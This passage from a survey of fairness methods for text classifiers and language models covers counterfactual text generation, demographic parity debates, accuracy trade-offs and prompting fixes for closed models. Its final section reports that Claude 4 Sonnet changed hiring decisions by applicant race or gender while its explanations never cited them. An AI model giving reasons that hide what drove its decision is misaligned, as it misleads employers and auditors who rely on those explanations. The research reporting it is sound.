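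Restricting swaps to harmless comments can't fully solve the problem. The researchers note that a harmless comment about "black power" can become toxic when it refers to "white power" instead. A developer needs people who understand the language and its history to decide which pairs of comments should be treated the same, and their answers may differ between countries or tasks.

### Swapping several words at once

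A single swap can also produce an implausible text. If "Jewish" replaces "Christian" in a sentence about going to church, the classifier may react to the odd combination. In *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification*, Lohia (2022) swapped identity words both individually and in combination, so that "Christian" could become "Jewish" and "church" could become "synagogue" in the same sentence. Lohia used a grammar checker and language models to filter out unrealistic results.

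Lohia measured the flip rate, the share of texts for which at least one swap changes the classifier's prediction. On a set of online comments, it rose from 3.11% with single swaps to 4.38% with combinations, and for race alone from 4.47% to 6.83%. Some increase was likely regardless of the quality of the new texts, because the combined method includes all the single swaps and adds more.

Many of the replacements change more than a person's group. Lohia took many of them from antonyms in a thesaurus, so "god" becomes "devil", "police" becomes "civilian" and "medication" becomes "hindrance". One version of the method also reverses words that influence the classifier, which turns "a polite white man" into "a rude black woman". A toxicity classifier could reasonably react to the change from "polite" to "rude", so a higher flip rate doesn't necessarily mean the method found more bias.

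### Counterfactual texts written by language models

Language models can change references that no word list contains. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues, 2022) used language models to rewrite comments from Civil Comments to test a toxicity classifier. The models produced complex counterfactuals that earlier methods could not.

Researchers have since applied the idea to longer material. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) used GPT-4o to find passages with particular cues in call transcripts, then created variants and compared an automated system's grades across versions of the same call. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) had GPT-4o mini write pairs of prompts about, for example, gay and straight men. The model wrote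 unrelated prompts at first, and produced proper pairs only after the researchers added numbered steps and an example.

Such texts are useful only if the rewriting changed what it was supposed to and nothing else. The most direct check is to ask people. *It's How You Ask* (2026) rewrote users' prompts in styles associated with women or men. Four annotators then compared 60 rewritten prompts with the originals and rated, on a five-point scale, whether the task was still the same. The researchers discarded one annotator's ratings because that person had misunderstood the instructions. Agreement among the other three was 0.450 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Researchers usually want at least 0.67, even for tentative conclusions.

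This check covered only prompts of up to 500 characters. It also tested whether the rewrite kept the task, not whether a man would have written the "male" version, so a rewrite could pass and still be a stereotype.

Rewriting can also introduce signals of its own. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) found that after language models had rewritten people's texts, classifiers guessed slightly more often that the authors were male and much more often that they were Democrats, even when they were Republicans. If an auditor compares an original résumé with a rewritten one, some of the difference may come from the rewriting rather than the change of group. A better design compares two rewrites, one for each group.

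Randomness can cause a similar error when the system under test is itself a language model, because it may answer the same prompt differently each time. For this reason, *Position* (2026) recommends paired prompts with controlled random seeds.

These precautions don't determine which facts should change, and two papers from late 2026 handle this in opposite ways. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* changes only the demographic wording of a prompt. In *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, a language model also changes any other features it predicts the attribute affects. The first approach would keep the applicant's 13 years of schooling, while the second might raise it to 15.

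The second paper works with tabular records and gives the language model no causal rules. The researchers check the results against a causal graph that an algorithm estimates from the data. They describe this as a practical proxy and not as evidence of exact causal effects.

*LIBERTy* (2026) avoids the problem of the missing equations by starting from explicit causal models, including one for CV screening, so the correct counterfactual is known. This can show how well a method recovers that counterfactual, but only for invented people whose lives follow the researchers' equations. The paper also tests four prompts that differ in which concepts the language model may change.

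### Is sex or race a separate cause?

Some philosophers and social scientists think the problem goes beyond missing equations. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, object to an assumption called modularity. In a modular causal model, each arrow represents a separate mechanism, and a researcher can change one mechanism without changing the others.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use Catholicism as an example. A modeller could draw "Catholic" as a cause of going to Mass on Sunday and of believing that the Pope is infallible. If the model is modular, all Catholics could attend a synagogue on Saturdays instead, and "Catholic" would keep its meaning and its other effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think this is a mistake, because such practices help make Catholicism what it is. The religion would not be the same if nobody went to Mass, even though one Catholic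 can skip it.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make the same argument about sex, using graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. This gap arose because women applied more often to competitive departments, and it vanished within departments. A causal model treats choice of department as an effect of sex and separates it from any direct effect of sex on admission. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that patterns like the association of mathematics with men are part of what sex means in society.

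Those patterns are also why discrimination is a special kind of wrong. Rejecting applicants because they have attached earlobes would be irrational and perhaps unkind, but earlobes don't determine anyone's standing in society. If a model removes the social meaning of sex to isolate its effect, it reduces sex to a physical trait more like earlobe shape.

In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) ask what a researcher changes when changing someone's race. If race is a biological trait, the change makes sense, but they regard that view as scientifically outdated. If races don't exist, there is nothing to change. If race is a product of history and power, they doubt that anyone can change it separately from those. They add that the answer to a counterfactual question depends on which imagined worlds count as similar to ours, and that different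 choices can give contradictory answers.

Kusner and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They treat "changing race" as shorthand for many specific changes, each of which may be possible even if making them all at once is not. Experimenters already randomise the names on job applications, for example, which changes the race that an employer perceives. Kasirzadeh and Smart answer that we must still say what race is before we can say what people perceive. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, finds their argument unconvincing, because a complex concept can still have aspects that act as causes.

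The reply about names is a good one when the goal is to test a classifier. An employer can check whether a résumé passes with the name "Greg" and fails with the name "Jamal", and the result matters whatever the correct account of race is. Garg and colleagues defend word swapping in the same way, since they change words and not people. The objection is much stronger against a claim to have generated the résumé that a Black applicant would have written if he were white.

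Another reply is to separate fair influences from unfair ones. In the path-specific version of counterfactual fairness, a developer marks some routes from group to outcome as acceptable and holds the features on them fixed. Kusner and colleagues suggest that this may suit the Berkeley admissions case, if applicants choose their departments freely. In the letter example, holding schooling at 13 years leaves the text at 30 terms, so the classifier now counts as fair. An employer might defend this because schooling is a real qualification, while a critic might say that unequal schooling is itself unfair.

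*Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) applies a similar approach to texts and profiles written by language models. It distinguishes differences that come directly from the protected attribute, through another generated attribute, or from associated background characteristics. Developers can then state which differences they consider unfair. This doesn't answer Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection, because separating these sources requires the modularity they reject.

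### Is counterfactual fairness just demographic parity?

In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) use two theorems to argue that the causal definition adds little to the simple requirement that a classifier accept the same share of each group.

The first is that every counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity. The proof assumes that background factors are unrelated to group. Under that assumption, 2U₁ + U₂ in the letter example has the same distribution in both groups, so any cut-off accepts the same share of each. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves the same result for Berkeley when no hidden factor influences both sex and the other variables.

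Silva accepts this for the simplest kind of causal model, but not in general. A predictor that uses a fact related to a person's ethnicity but not caused by it, such as where their grandparents lived, could be counterfactually fair and still accept different shares of each group. Path-specific versions of counterfactual fairness have no simple connection to demographic parity either.

Under the second, more controversial theorem, any predictor that satisfies demographic parity can be turned into a counterfactually fair one. Rosenblatt and Witter do this by treating the predictor's own output as the background factor. Since changing the group doesn't change that factor, the prediction stays the same.

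Silva objects that this invents a causal model to fit the predictor. Suppose half the people in each of two groups write formal letters, and a classifier accepts only those people, so it satisfies demographic parity. Perhaps everyone would write in the same style if they belonged to the other group, in which case the classifier treats everyone fairly. Or perhaps everyone would switch styles, in which case every applicant would have got the opposite answer. No data could show which is true, because nobody can observe the same person in both groups.

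Silva's proof uses normally distributed scores, and counterfactual fairness depends on the unknown correlation between a person's actual score and the score they would have had in the other group.

Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that their result doesn't hold if someone else has already specified the causal model. Silva is therefore right that counterfactual fairness and demographic parity differ, at least if a counterfactual is supposed to describe a real person. But for text, nobody can verify the causal model, so a developer who calls a classifier counterfactually fair is relying on assumptions that the data can't confirm.

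Group fairness measures can sometimes provide a partial test of counterfactual fairness. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, show that the right measure depends on how the data came about. Counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity in their model of measurement error, to equalised odds when the label affects who enters the dataset, and to calibration when the other features affect who enters. A developer who knows which case applies can run this test without generating counterfactual texts, but needs protected-attribute labels.

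## How much accuracy do the methods cost?

Published estimates vary widely, and include a loss of about 12 percentage points of accuracy on Bias in Bios and a gain of more than three on Moji. Demographic parity makes some errors unavoidable when the true outcome is more common in one group than in another. Beyond those errors, the measured change in accuracy depends heavily on the test data and the settings researchers choose for each method. On the standard text datasets, well-tuned methods often lower accuracy by less than one point, but overall accuracy doesn't show which group's predictions became less accurate.

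### Errors that demographic parity forces

In the earlier pool of 500 men and 500 women, 80 men (16%) and 20 women (4%) are surgeons. Suppose a developer has a perfect classifier but must make it label the same share of each group as surgeons. If that share is 10%, the classifier misses 30 male surgeons and wrongly labels 30 women, an error rate of 6% in each group. If the share is 4%, it misses 60 male surgeons, so the error rate is 12% for men and zero for women. In both cases, the two error rates add up to 12 percentage points.

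Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that no classifier that satisfies demographic parity can do better:

men's error rate + women's error rate ≥ |share of surgeons among men − share of surgeons among women|

If a classifier labels a share p of a group as surgeons, its error rate in that group is at least the difference between p and the true share. Demographic parity requires the same p for both groups. Since their true shares are 0.16 and 0.04, the two error rates add up to at least |0.16 − p| + |0.04 − p|, which is never below 0.12. At least one group must therefore have an error rate of 6% or more. If the developer accepts a demographic parity gap of 5 points, the minimum sum of the error rates falls from 12 points to 7.

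Overall accuracy can hide this loss of accuracy when one group is small. With 950 men and 50 women, and base rates unchanged, a classifier could label 16% of each group as surgeons with no errors among the men. It would mislabel six of the 50 women, an error rate of 12% for women but only 0.6% overall.

Equal opportunity and equalised odds have no such minimum, because a perfect classifier satisfies both. They can still reduce an imperfect classifier's accuracy, as the separate thresholds for men and women did. Combining equalised odds with demographic parity is much harder, and *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) examines when the two are compatible. In the pool of 1,000 people, a classifier with equal error rates for men and women would label 0.16 × TPR + 0.84 × FPR of the men and 0.04 × TPR + 0.96 × FPR of the women as surgeons, where FPR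 is the false positive rate. These shares match only if TPR equals FPR, which means the classifier is as likely to pick a non-surgeon as a surgeon.

### How the test set changes the measured cost

Accuracy compares predictions with recorded labels, so if the labels are biased, correcting for the bias can lower measured accuracy. Suppose 20 of 100 female applicants would do a job well, but past managers rated only 15 of those 20 as good. A classifier that picks exactly those 20 is marked wrong on five, while one that copies the managers' ratings is marked wrong on none. Elsafoury, Katsigiannis and Ramzan (2023), in *On Bias and Fairness in NLP*, list biased labels as one source of unfairness in toxicity classifiers, but they could not measure the effect because their dataset has no information about the people who labelled the comments.

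Correct labels can also mislead if the test set has the same skew as the training set. In a benchmark of eight methods, Shen and colleagues tested classifiers on Moji's balanced test set. The uncorrected classifier was 72.3% accurate with a TPR gap of 38.8 points, and diverse adversaries changed these figures to 75.6% and 9.6 points. If the gap was about the same for happy and sad tweets, we can work out how each classifier would do on a test set with the 80-to-20 skew of the training data:

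| | Tweets that fit the training pattern | Tweets that break it | Balanced test set | Skewed test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 91.7% | 52.9% | 72.3% | 83.9% |
| Diverse adversaries | 80.4% | 70.8% | 75.6% | 78.4% |

The same correction gains about three points on one test set and loses more than five on the other.

Kuzmin, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Debiased Models*, found this reversal in practice. On Moji, fairness methods lowered accuracy on a skewed test set and raised it on a balanced one. On the nine most common occupations in Bias in Bios, balancing the test set removed much of the accuracy loss, but the methods still produced no notable gain.

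Moji's skew is artificial, so its balanced test set is probably the better guide. The choice is less clear for the biographies. Most surgeons in the data really are men, so a classifier that stops using gender as evidence will make more mistakes on similar biographies. That loss of accuracy is real, even if an employer thinks the gain in fairness is worth it.

The test set affects the measured gap too. Elsafoury and colleagues swapped identity words in their test comments so that every group appeared in the same contexts. For the same BERT classifier, the TPR gap for gender fell from 11.1 to 3.6 points, while the gap for religion rose from 2.7 to 6.2.

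A small loss of accuracy can also hide a larger problem with a classifier's confidence. Many organisations let a classifier decide the clear cases and send the uncertain ones to a person, which works only if the classifier is usually right when it is confident. Kuzmin and colleagues tested this by ranking predictions by confidence and tracking the error rate as they included less confident ones. On the skewed biographies, rebalancing lowered accuracy by only 0.9% in relative terms but made this error measure more than 25% worse. On the balanced test set, rebalancing made no notable difference to the measure.

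### Reading a trade-off curve

Most methods have a setting that controls how much accuracy the developer gives up for fairness, such as the weight λ in adversarial training or the number of directions that INLP removes. Researchers train the model at many settings and plot the accuracy and fairness gap of each result. They can ignore any setting if another one gives both higher accuracy and a smaller gap. The remaining points form a curve called the Pareto frontier, which shows the smallest gap available at each level of accuracy.

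If one method's curve is better everywhere, that method is the better choice, but the curves often cross. Suppose that at mild settings method A gives 82% accuracy with an 11-point gap, and method B gives 81% with a 12-point gap. At strong settings, A gives 74% with an 8-point gap, and B gives 77% with a 7-point gap. If a paper compares the methods at only mild or only strong settings, its recommendation will depend on which it used.

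*Fair Enough* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2023) showed that the ranking of INLP and three kinds of adversarial training depends on the rule used to choose each method's setting. The paper tested seven rules on Bias in Bios, with four groups that combined gender with economic status. Each of the four methods ranked first under at least one rule. INLP ranked first when the rule was to pick the most accurate model, but last by a wide margin when the rule was to pick the fairest.

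They ranked the chosen models by their distance from a perfect classifier:

distance = √((100 − accuracy)² + gap²)

An accuracy of 82% and a gap of 15 points give √(18² + 15²) = 23.4. The formula treats a point of accuracy and a point of fairness as equally valuable, and an employer or website may not agree. To avoid choosing a single setting, Han and colleagues also proposed comparing the area under each method's whole curve. On that measure, diverse adversaries came first with 44.5 and INLP last with 39.8. The whole curve includes settings that nobody would use, so the researchers also suggested restricting the area to acceptable levels of accuracy or fairness.

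INLP's published results illustrate the problem with single points. In Han and colleagues' rebalancing experiments, INLP lowered accuracy on Bias in Bios from 82.3% to 70.5% and left a gap of 6.7 points. In Shen and colleagues' benchmark, it left accuracy at 82.3% with a gap of 11.4 points. INLP therefore appears to lower accuracy by about 12 points in the first study and not at all in the second. Shen and colleagues attribute the improved results of INLP and several other methods to better tuning and model selection.

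### Comparisons under one protocol

Shen and colleagues ran all eight methods with the same software and the same rule for choosing settings. The table shows six of them. "Equalising losses" adds a penalty when the training error for a task label differs between groups.

| Method | Moji accuracy | Moji TPR gap | Bios accuracy | Bios TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 38.8 | 82.3% | 14.9 |
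| Rebalancing | 75.4% | 12.3 | 83.8% | 9.5 |
| One adversary | 75.6% | 10.7 | 81.7% | 9.3 |
| Diverse adversaries | 75.6% | 9.6 | 81.9% | 9.4 |
| Equalising losses | 75.3% | 10.8 | 81.8% | 11.1 |
| Contrastive training | 75.7% | 12.2 | 82.1% | 15.7 |
| INLP | 73.3% | 14.4 | 82.3% | 11.4 |

On Moji, every method beat the uncorrected model on both measures. On Bias in Bios, only rebalancing clearly improved both. Most of the other methods narrowed the gap but lost up to 0.6 points of accuracy. Contrastive training did slightly worse than the uncorrected model on both measures.

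Even rebalancing's effect on accuracy is uncertain. It raised accuracy by 1.6 points here but lowered it by 2.9 points in Han and colleagues' earlier experiment on the same dataset. That 4.5-point gap is larger than the difference between any two methods in the Bios accuracy column.

Each standard dataset also has only one mix of groups and task labels. *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness* (Han, Shen and colleagues, 2022) varied the mix in the training data and kept the test data fixed. For instance, it changed the share of women among nurses from 90% to 50% and then to 10%. When half of the training tweets were happy, as in the original Moji, all the methods except INLP performed about equally well. When 90% were happy, the best methods were reweighting and a version of loss equalising that also corrects for rare task labels. On the biographies, adversarial training did best when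 only the gender balance within occupations was varied.

Some methods failed when groups became very small. Discarding texts to balance the biographies reduced accuracy because it left too little training data. A method that resamples texts during training stopped with an error when a group was almost empty.

The ranking changed again when the task was to predict how positive a Facebook post was on a scale from 1 to 9. INLP, the weakest method on the tweets, came first. It raised the correlation between predicted and actual scores from 0.63 to 0.70 and narrowed the difference between male and female authors. Reweighting barely changed either result. The researchers suspect that a simple linear method suited this small dataset, while the more complex ones overfitted.

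Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis (2023), in *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability*, tested five methods on 10,000 biographies from five medical occupations. They measured performance with the F1 score, which counts both missed cases and false positives, averaged over the occupations. Every method kept the overall score within 0.5 points of the uncorrected model's 88.1, but only one clearly narrowed the gap between men and women. Replacing gendered words and names with neutral ones widened the gap from the uncorrected model's 2.0 points to 4.2, the largest of the five methods.

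The same replacement scored highest when the researchers made the training data extremely skewed, so that all the nurses and psychologists were women and all the surgeons, dentists and physicians were men. It scored about 82 for both genders, while no other method scored above 61 for either. None of the other methods in that test recognised any male nurses.

*Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) found equally mixed results for hate speech. It applied six methods to BERT classifiers trained on comments that mention race, gender or religion. Accuracy rose or fell by less than two points, and no method improved every fairness measure. For race, counterfactual data augmentation reduced the average effect of swapping identity words from 3.2 to 0.5 on the paper's scale. But it also lowered accuracy from 78.4% to 76.8% and widened the TPR gap between comments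 about Black and white people from 10.0 to 18.5 points. Balancing the groups reduced the TPR gap for gender from 12.0 to 5.4 points, but did not reduce the gap for race.

Testing candidate models in advance may not identify the best one. Wang and colleagues found that ranking models by group fairness on a validation set predicted their group fairness ranking on the test set no better than chance. The validation sets contained only 200 to 500 texts, so larger ones might work better.

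### Levelling down

A gap can close because the worse-served group gains or because the better-served group loses, which researchers call levelling down. In the surgeon example, raising only the men's threshold closes the gap without helping any women.

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) explains why common methods tend to make some people in the better-served group worse off. Most group fairness criteria require equal rates but don't specify how high the rates should be. For example, a classifier that rejects everyone satisfies demographic parity. Changing the least certain decisions in both groups equalizes the rates with the smallest loss of accuracy, so a method that also tries to keep accuracy high tends to turn some decisions against people in the better-served group.

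A fairness measure based only on the gap between groups can give a better score to a classifier that is worse for every group. *Fair Without Leveling Down* (Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues, 2023) compares a classifier with true positive rates of 0.50 and 0.60 for its worst- and best-served groups with one that reaches 0.65 and 0.95. The second is better for both groups, but the first scores as fairer on a common measure based on the ratio of the two rates.

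Some researchers propose a fairness measure that also counts how well a classifier serves the worst-off group. Popular in-processing methods did not improve on a simple baseline by that measure. The researchers add that harm to the best- and worst-served groups is easy to miss when a study combines several attributes, because most people then belong to neither group and overall accuracy hardly changes.

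Brandl and colleagues' results for individual groups include a small example on text. These are the F1 scores on the biographies for three of their five methods:

| Method | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.5 | 87.5 | 2.0 |
| Oversampling rare groups | 83.8 | 87.5 | 3.7 |
| Extra weight for groups with high error | 84.2 | 86.4 | 2.2 |
| Penalty on very confident predictions | 85.6 | 86.6 | 1.0 |

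The confidence penalty halved the gap, but almost entirely by lowering the score for women. The score for men rose by only 0.1 points. Giving extra weight to groups with high error lowered both scores and left a slightly larger gap.

The same penalty had the opposite effect on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The score rose from 83.1 to 84.2 for cases against Eastern European states and from 83.3 to 87.1 for cases against other states, so the gap widened from 0.2 to 2.9 points. A developer who looked only at the gap would reject a model that was better for both groups. But the test set had only 500 cases, and if its mix was similar to the training data's, only about 100 involved states outside Eastern Europe. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

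The Moji figures calculated earlier show both levelling up and levelling down. Accuracy rose by about 18 points on tweets that break the training pattern and fell by about 11 on tweets that fit it. That loss is easier to defend because the original classifier got some of those tweets right only by guessing the mood from the dialect. Readers can't distinguish between these cases from a table that gives only overall accuracy and the gap, so researchers should also publish each group's score.

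### When the cost is small

Some methods seem to improve fairness with almost no loss of accuracy. Kuzmin and colleagues found that weighting texts so that every combination of occupation and gender counted equally raised fairness on the skewed biographies from 90.5 to 92.6, where 100 means no gap, without making the classifier's confidence less reliable. But they used only the nine most common occupations. With all 28, Han and colleagues found that the same kind of balancing lowered accuracy by 7.6 points. The two studies also trained their models differently, but this method is most likely to struggle with rare occupations because it gives their few texts very large weights.

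Wang and colleagues had good results from penalizing a classifier for relying on identity words, as measured by methods that explain its predictions. One version raised accuracy for gender and improved three of the four fairness measures. An earlier study by Dimanov and colleagues found that reducing reliance on such features could make both accuracy and fairness worse. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to tuning, since the earlier study chose its settings for accuracy alone, while they chose theirs using a score that combined accuracy and fairness. However, they chose a separate model for each fairness measure, so a developer who can deploy only one model may not get all of these improvements.

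A method that reduces accuracy only slightly can still take much longer to train. In Han and colleagues' experiments, diverse adversaries took 109 times as long to train as the uncorrected model on Moji, but only 2.4 times as long on Bias in Bios.

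## Which methods still work when the model is closed or very large?

Most of the experiments described so far used models that the researchers could retrain and inspect. A company that screens résumés with a commercial language model usually can't do either, but it can still change what it sends to the model and what it does with the answers. Adjusting the answers has the best evidence for narrowing gaps between groups, but the company needs probabilities from the model and its own protected-attribute labels to do it. Telling the model to be fair is much easier but much less reliable.

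### What each level of access allows

A user who has a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, can retrain the model and read or change its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. Some users get only a finished representation of each text, and others get token probabilities, the model's estimates of how likely each word or part of a word is to come next. Users with the least access see only the text of the answer.

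| Access | Methods that work | Methods ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | All four kinds | None |
| Representations | Training a new final layer, with rebalancing, erasure or a fairness penalty | Retraining the encoder, editing activations while the model runs |
| Token probabilities | Calibration, thresholds and other post-processing | Erasure, adversarial training |
| Text alone | Editing the input, fairness instructions, tests that swap names | Thresholds, unless the user can estimate probabilities |

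Rebalancing changes only the training data, so it has no effect until someone trains the model on that data. It therefore works on a closed model only if the provider offers to train a version for the customer.

Even token probabilities are not always available. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that a grader based on OpenAI's GPT-5 had to rely on the words of its answers because the model gave no probabilities. A user can estimate a probability by asking the same question many times with some randomness, but the estimate is rough even after 100 answers, with a standard error of five percentage points if the true probability is 50%.

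### Repeating the correction for every version

Even for developers who have the weights, retraining is slow and can make a model perform worse. In tests by Xiao and colleagues, counterfactual data augmentation was the most effective existing method, but it took 15 hours of training and lowered the language understanding scores of four Llama chat models by 1.83% on average. A provider that updated three models four times a year and corrected each for five attributes separately would need 60 runs a year. At 15 hours per run, that would take 900 hours, and larger models would take longer.

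An update can also change the bias that the correction was meant to remove. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 language models the same fictitious applications under names typical of Black or white Americans. Each model decided whether to call the applicant, for 24,024 pairs of applications. These are the results for three OpenAI models:

| Model | Release | Share called back | White rate minus Black rate |
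|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | −0.61 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | −0.14 points (not significant) |

A correction that raised the callback rate for Black applicants by 2.12 points would have closed the gap in the first model. The same increase in the second would have widened the gap in favour of Black applicants from 0.61 to 2.73 points. Across all 14 models, the share of applicants called back ranged from 13% to 91% with identical instructions, so a company that changes models may also have to reset its thresholds.

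Some corrections partly carry over from one model to another. Atwood, Scherrer and colleagues (2024), in *Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions*, trained a small add-on to adjust the toxicity probabilities from Google's PaLM 2 S. It used a separate, much simpler text encoder to represent each comment, so it didn't need access to the language model's internals. When they applied it unchanged to the larger PaLM 2 L, it still made false positive rates more equal across groups, but it reduced performance more than on the original model. A company could reuse such an add-on for a while after a model update if it measured the gap in false positive rates again.

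### Building a fair classifier from a closed model's probabilities

Xian and colleagues keep the language model as it is and train a small classifier on its outputs. For a biography, they ask the model two multiple-choice questions, one about the person's occupation and one about their sex. They then combine the log probabilities of the answers:

q(a, k) = q_A(a) + q_Y(k)

Here q_A(a) is the log probability of sex a, and q_Y(k) is the log probability of occupation k. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so if the model gives "woman" 70% and "surgeon" 46%, the combination "woman and surgeon" gets 0.70 × 0.46 = 0.32. With two sexes and 28 occupations, each biography becomes a list of 56 numbers.

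The next step calibrates these numbers with logistic regression on labelled biographies:

calibrated probabilities = softmax(Wq + c)

The regression learns W and c from the true occupations and sexes, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The researchers then used these calibrated probabilities to train classifiers with three existing fairness methods: two in-processing methods and the attribute-blind post-processing method described earlier. All three work without the person's recorded sex at decision time.

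Multiplying the two answers assumes that sex and occupation are unrelated once the text is known. This is a reasonable approximation when a biography contains pronouns. For tables of data, where the group is less obvious, the researchers first ask about the outcome and then about the group under each possible outcome:

P(a, k | x) = P(k | x) × P(a | k, x)

For example, they ask for a person's likely race, assuming the person earns more than $50,000. This takes three questions with two outcomes, but would take 29 with 28 occupations.

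They tested the method on five datasets, two of them text:

| Dataset | Form | Prediction | Protected attribute | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Table | Income above $50,000 | Sex | 2,000 |
| ACSIncome | Table | Income above $50,000 | Race | 10,000 |
| COMPAS | Table | Reoffending | Race | 2,000 |
| Bias in Bios | Text | Occupation | Sex | 20,000 |
| Civil Comments | Text | Toxicity | Religions mentioned | 20,000 |

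The researchers used GPT-4o and three open models, two versions of Llama 3.1 and one of Gemma 3. The open models allowed a comparison with classifiers trained on the full representations (embeddings). The researchers scored each method by the area under its trade-off curve, counting only accuracy above that of always choosing the most common answer and giving more weight to small gaps.

The classifiers trained on probabilities generally scored higher than those trained on embeddings, even though embeddings contain more information. For Adult, the probabilities consist of only four numbers, while an embedding from the smaller Llama model has 4,096. That is more than the 2,000 training examples, so a classifier trained on embeddings can easily learn accidental patterns.

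The probabilities' advantage depends on having little training data. On Adult, they did best with fewer than 1,000 training examples, then stopped improving. With somewhat more data, the original table columns did better, and with the most data, the embeddings did best. The researchers deliberately kept the training sets small in the main comparison, and they didn't vary the size for the text datasets. A developer with hundreds of thousands of labelled biographies and access to embeddings might therefore do better with the embeddings.

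GPT-4o's interface returned only the 20 most likely tokens, so at least eight of the 28 occupations had no probability. The researchers gave each missing occupation a log probability of −50, which makes its probability practically zero. This does little harm if the person's true occupation is among the top 20, but the classifier cannot rank the missing occupations by plausibility.

A language model can easily infer sex from these biographies. A simple classifier recovered the person's sex from the combined outputs with a balanced accuracy of 0.996, where 0.5 is chance. It reached 0.877 from the occupation probabilities alone, partly because men and women tend to have different occupations. As a result, leaving out the question about sex did not make the fair classifier worse on the biographies.

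Leaving out the question about race made no difference on COMPAS for the opposite reason. The outputs predicted race with a balanced accuracy of only 0.656, so the model's guesses added little. An anonymised résumé may be closer to this case than to a biography full of pronouns.

Like other attribute-blind methods, this one still needs protected-attribute labels for training. For the biographies, the researchers used 20,000 texts labelled with both sex and occupation to calibrate the outputs and train the classifier, and another 20,000 to choose its settings. After a model update, a company could reuse the labels but would have to run two queries on each of the 40,000 biographies. Those 80,000 queries would cost far less than retraining a language model. If the new version returned no probabilities, estimating them from 100 answers to each query would require 8 million answers.

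### Asking the model to be fair

The simplest fix is to add an instruction to the prompt, which requires no labels and only text access to the model. Atwood and colleagues tested three such instructions on Civil Comments. The first asked PaLM 2 S to be as fair as possible, the second added a reference to comments about religion, and the third named a specific group, such as Jewish people.

Without instructions, the model flagged harmless comments about Muslims 89% more often than those about Christians, and harmless comments about Jews 48% more often. With the instructions, it still flagged harmless comments about either group about 40% more often than those about Christians. Some wordings of the instructions left the gap wide, and those that narrowed it made the classifier perform worse. The add-on described above reduced the gap with little loss of performance. For classifiers trained on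 the model's embeddings, a fairness penalty during training worked even better.

Such instructions are unlikely to help much, because equal false positive rates depend on many decisions together. The model classifies one comment at a time, without a record of how many harmless comments about each religion it has already flagged. However, the researchers tried only three instructions on one model, which is now old, so other wordings or newer models might work better.

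Another option is to put examples with correct answers in the prompt. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) compares eight methods of this kind with eight classical fairness methods. The data were tables about income, reoffending and credit, not text, and the researchers turned each row into a sentence for the language model. Most of the prompting methods used 16 examples selected according to group and outcome. In one, all 16 people came from the disadvantaged group and had the favourable outcome.

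With GPT-4o-mini, the prompting methods did worse on average than the classical methods, which had 60% smaller TPR gaps and 11% higher accuracy in relative terms. On COMPAS with race as the attribute, the unaided language model had a TPR gap of 78 percentage points. The best way of choosing examples reduced this to 18.5 points, while the classical methods averaged about 9.5. Stronger models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, did not change the conclusion on the income data.

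Li and colleagues also explain that earlier studies of these methods looked more promising because their test sets had equal numbers from every combination of group and outcome. When they replaced such a test set with a random sample, the average TPR gap grew by 50% and the demographic parity gap more than doubled. The comparison with classical methods might turn out differently for text, because ordinary models handle tables well and language models have a bigger advantage on free text.

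### Why fairness instructions fail in realistic hiring tests

A typical test of hiring bias gives a model the same résumé under different names and compares how often it recommends an interview. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, confirmed earlier findings that instructions against bias bring the gap in recommendations close to zero in such tests. They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page.

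The gaps returned, even though the instructions were the same. Adding details about Meta widened the gap for the open model Mistral Small 24B from 2 percentage points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6–9 points, and the largest gap in any main test was 12. All the gaps favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

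Small changes to the prompt had effects that would be hard to predict. The gap disappeared when the researchers asked the commercial models to explain their reasoning before answering, but it returned when they also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Claude 4 Sonnet reversed its decision on 63 résumés when the apparent group changed, but its explanations never mentioned race or gender as a reason.

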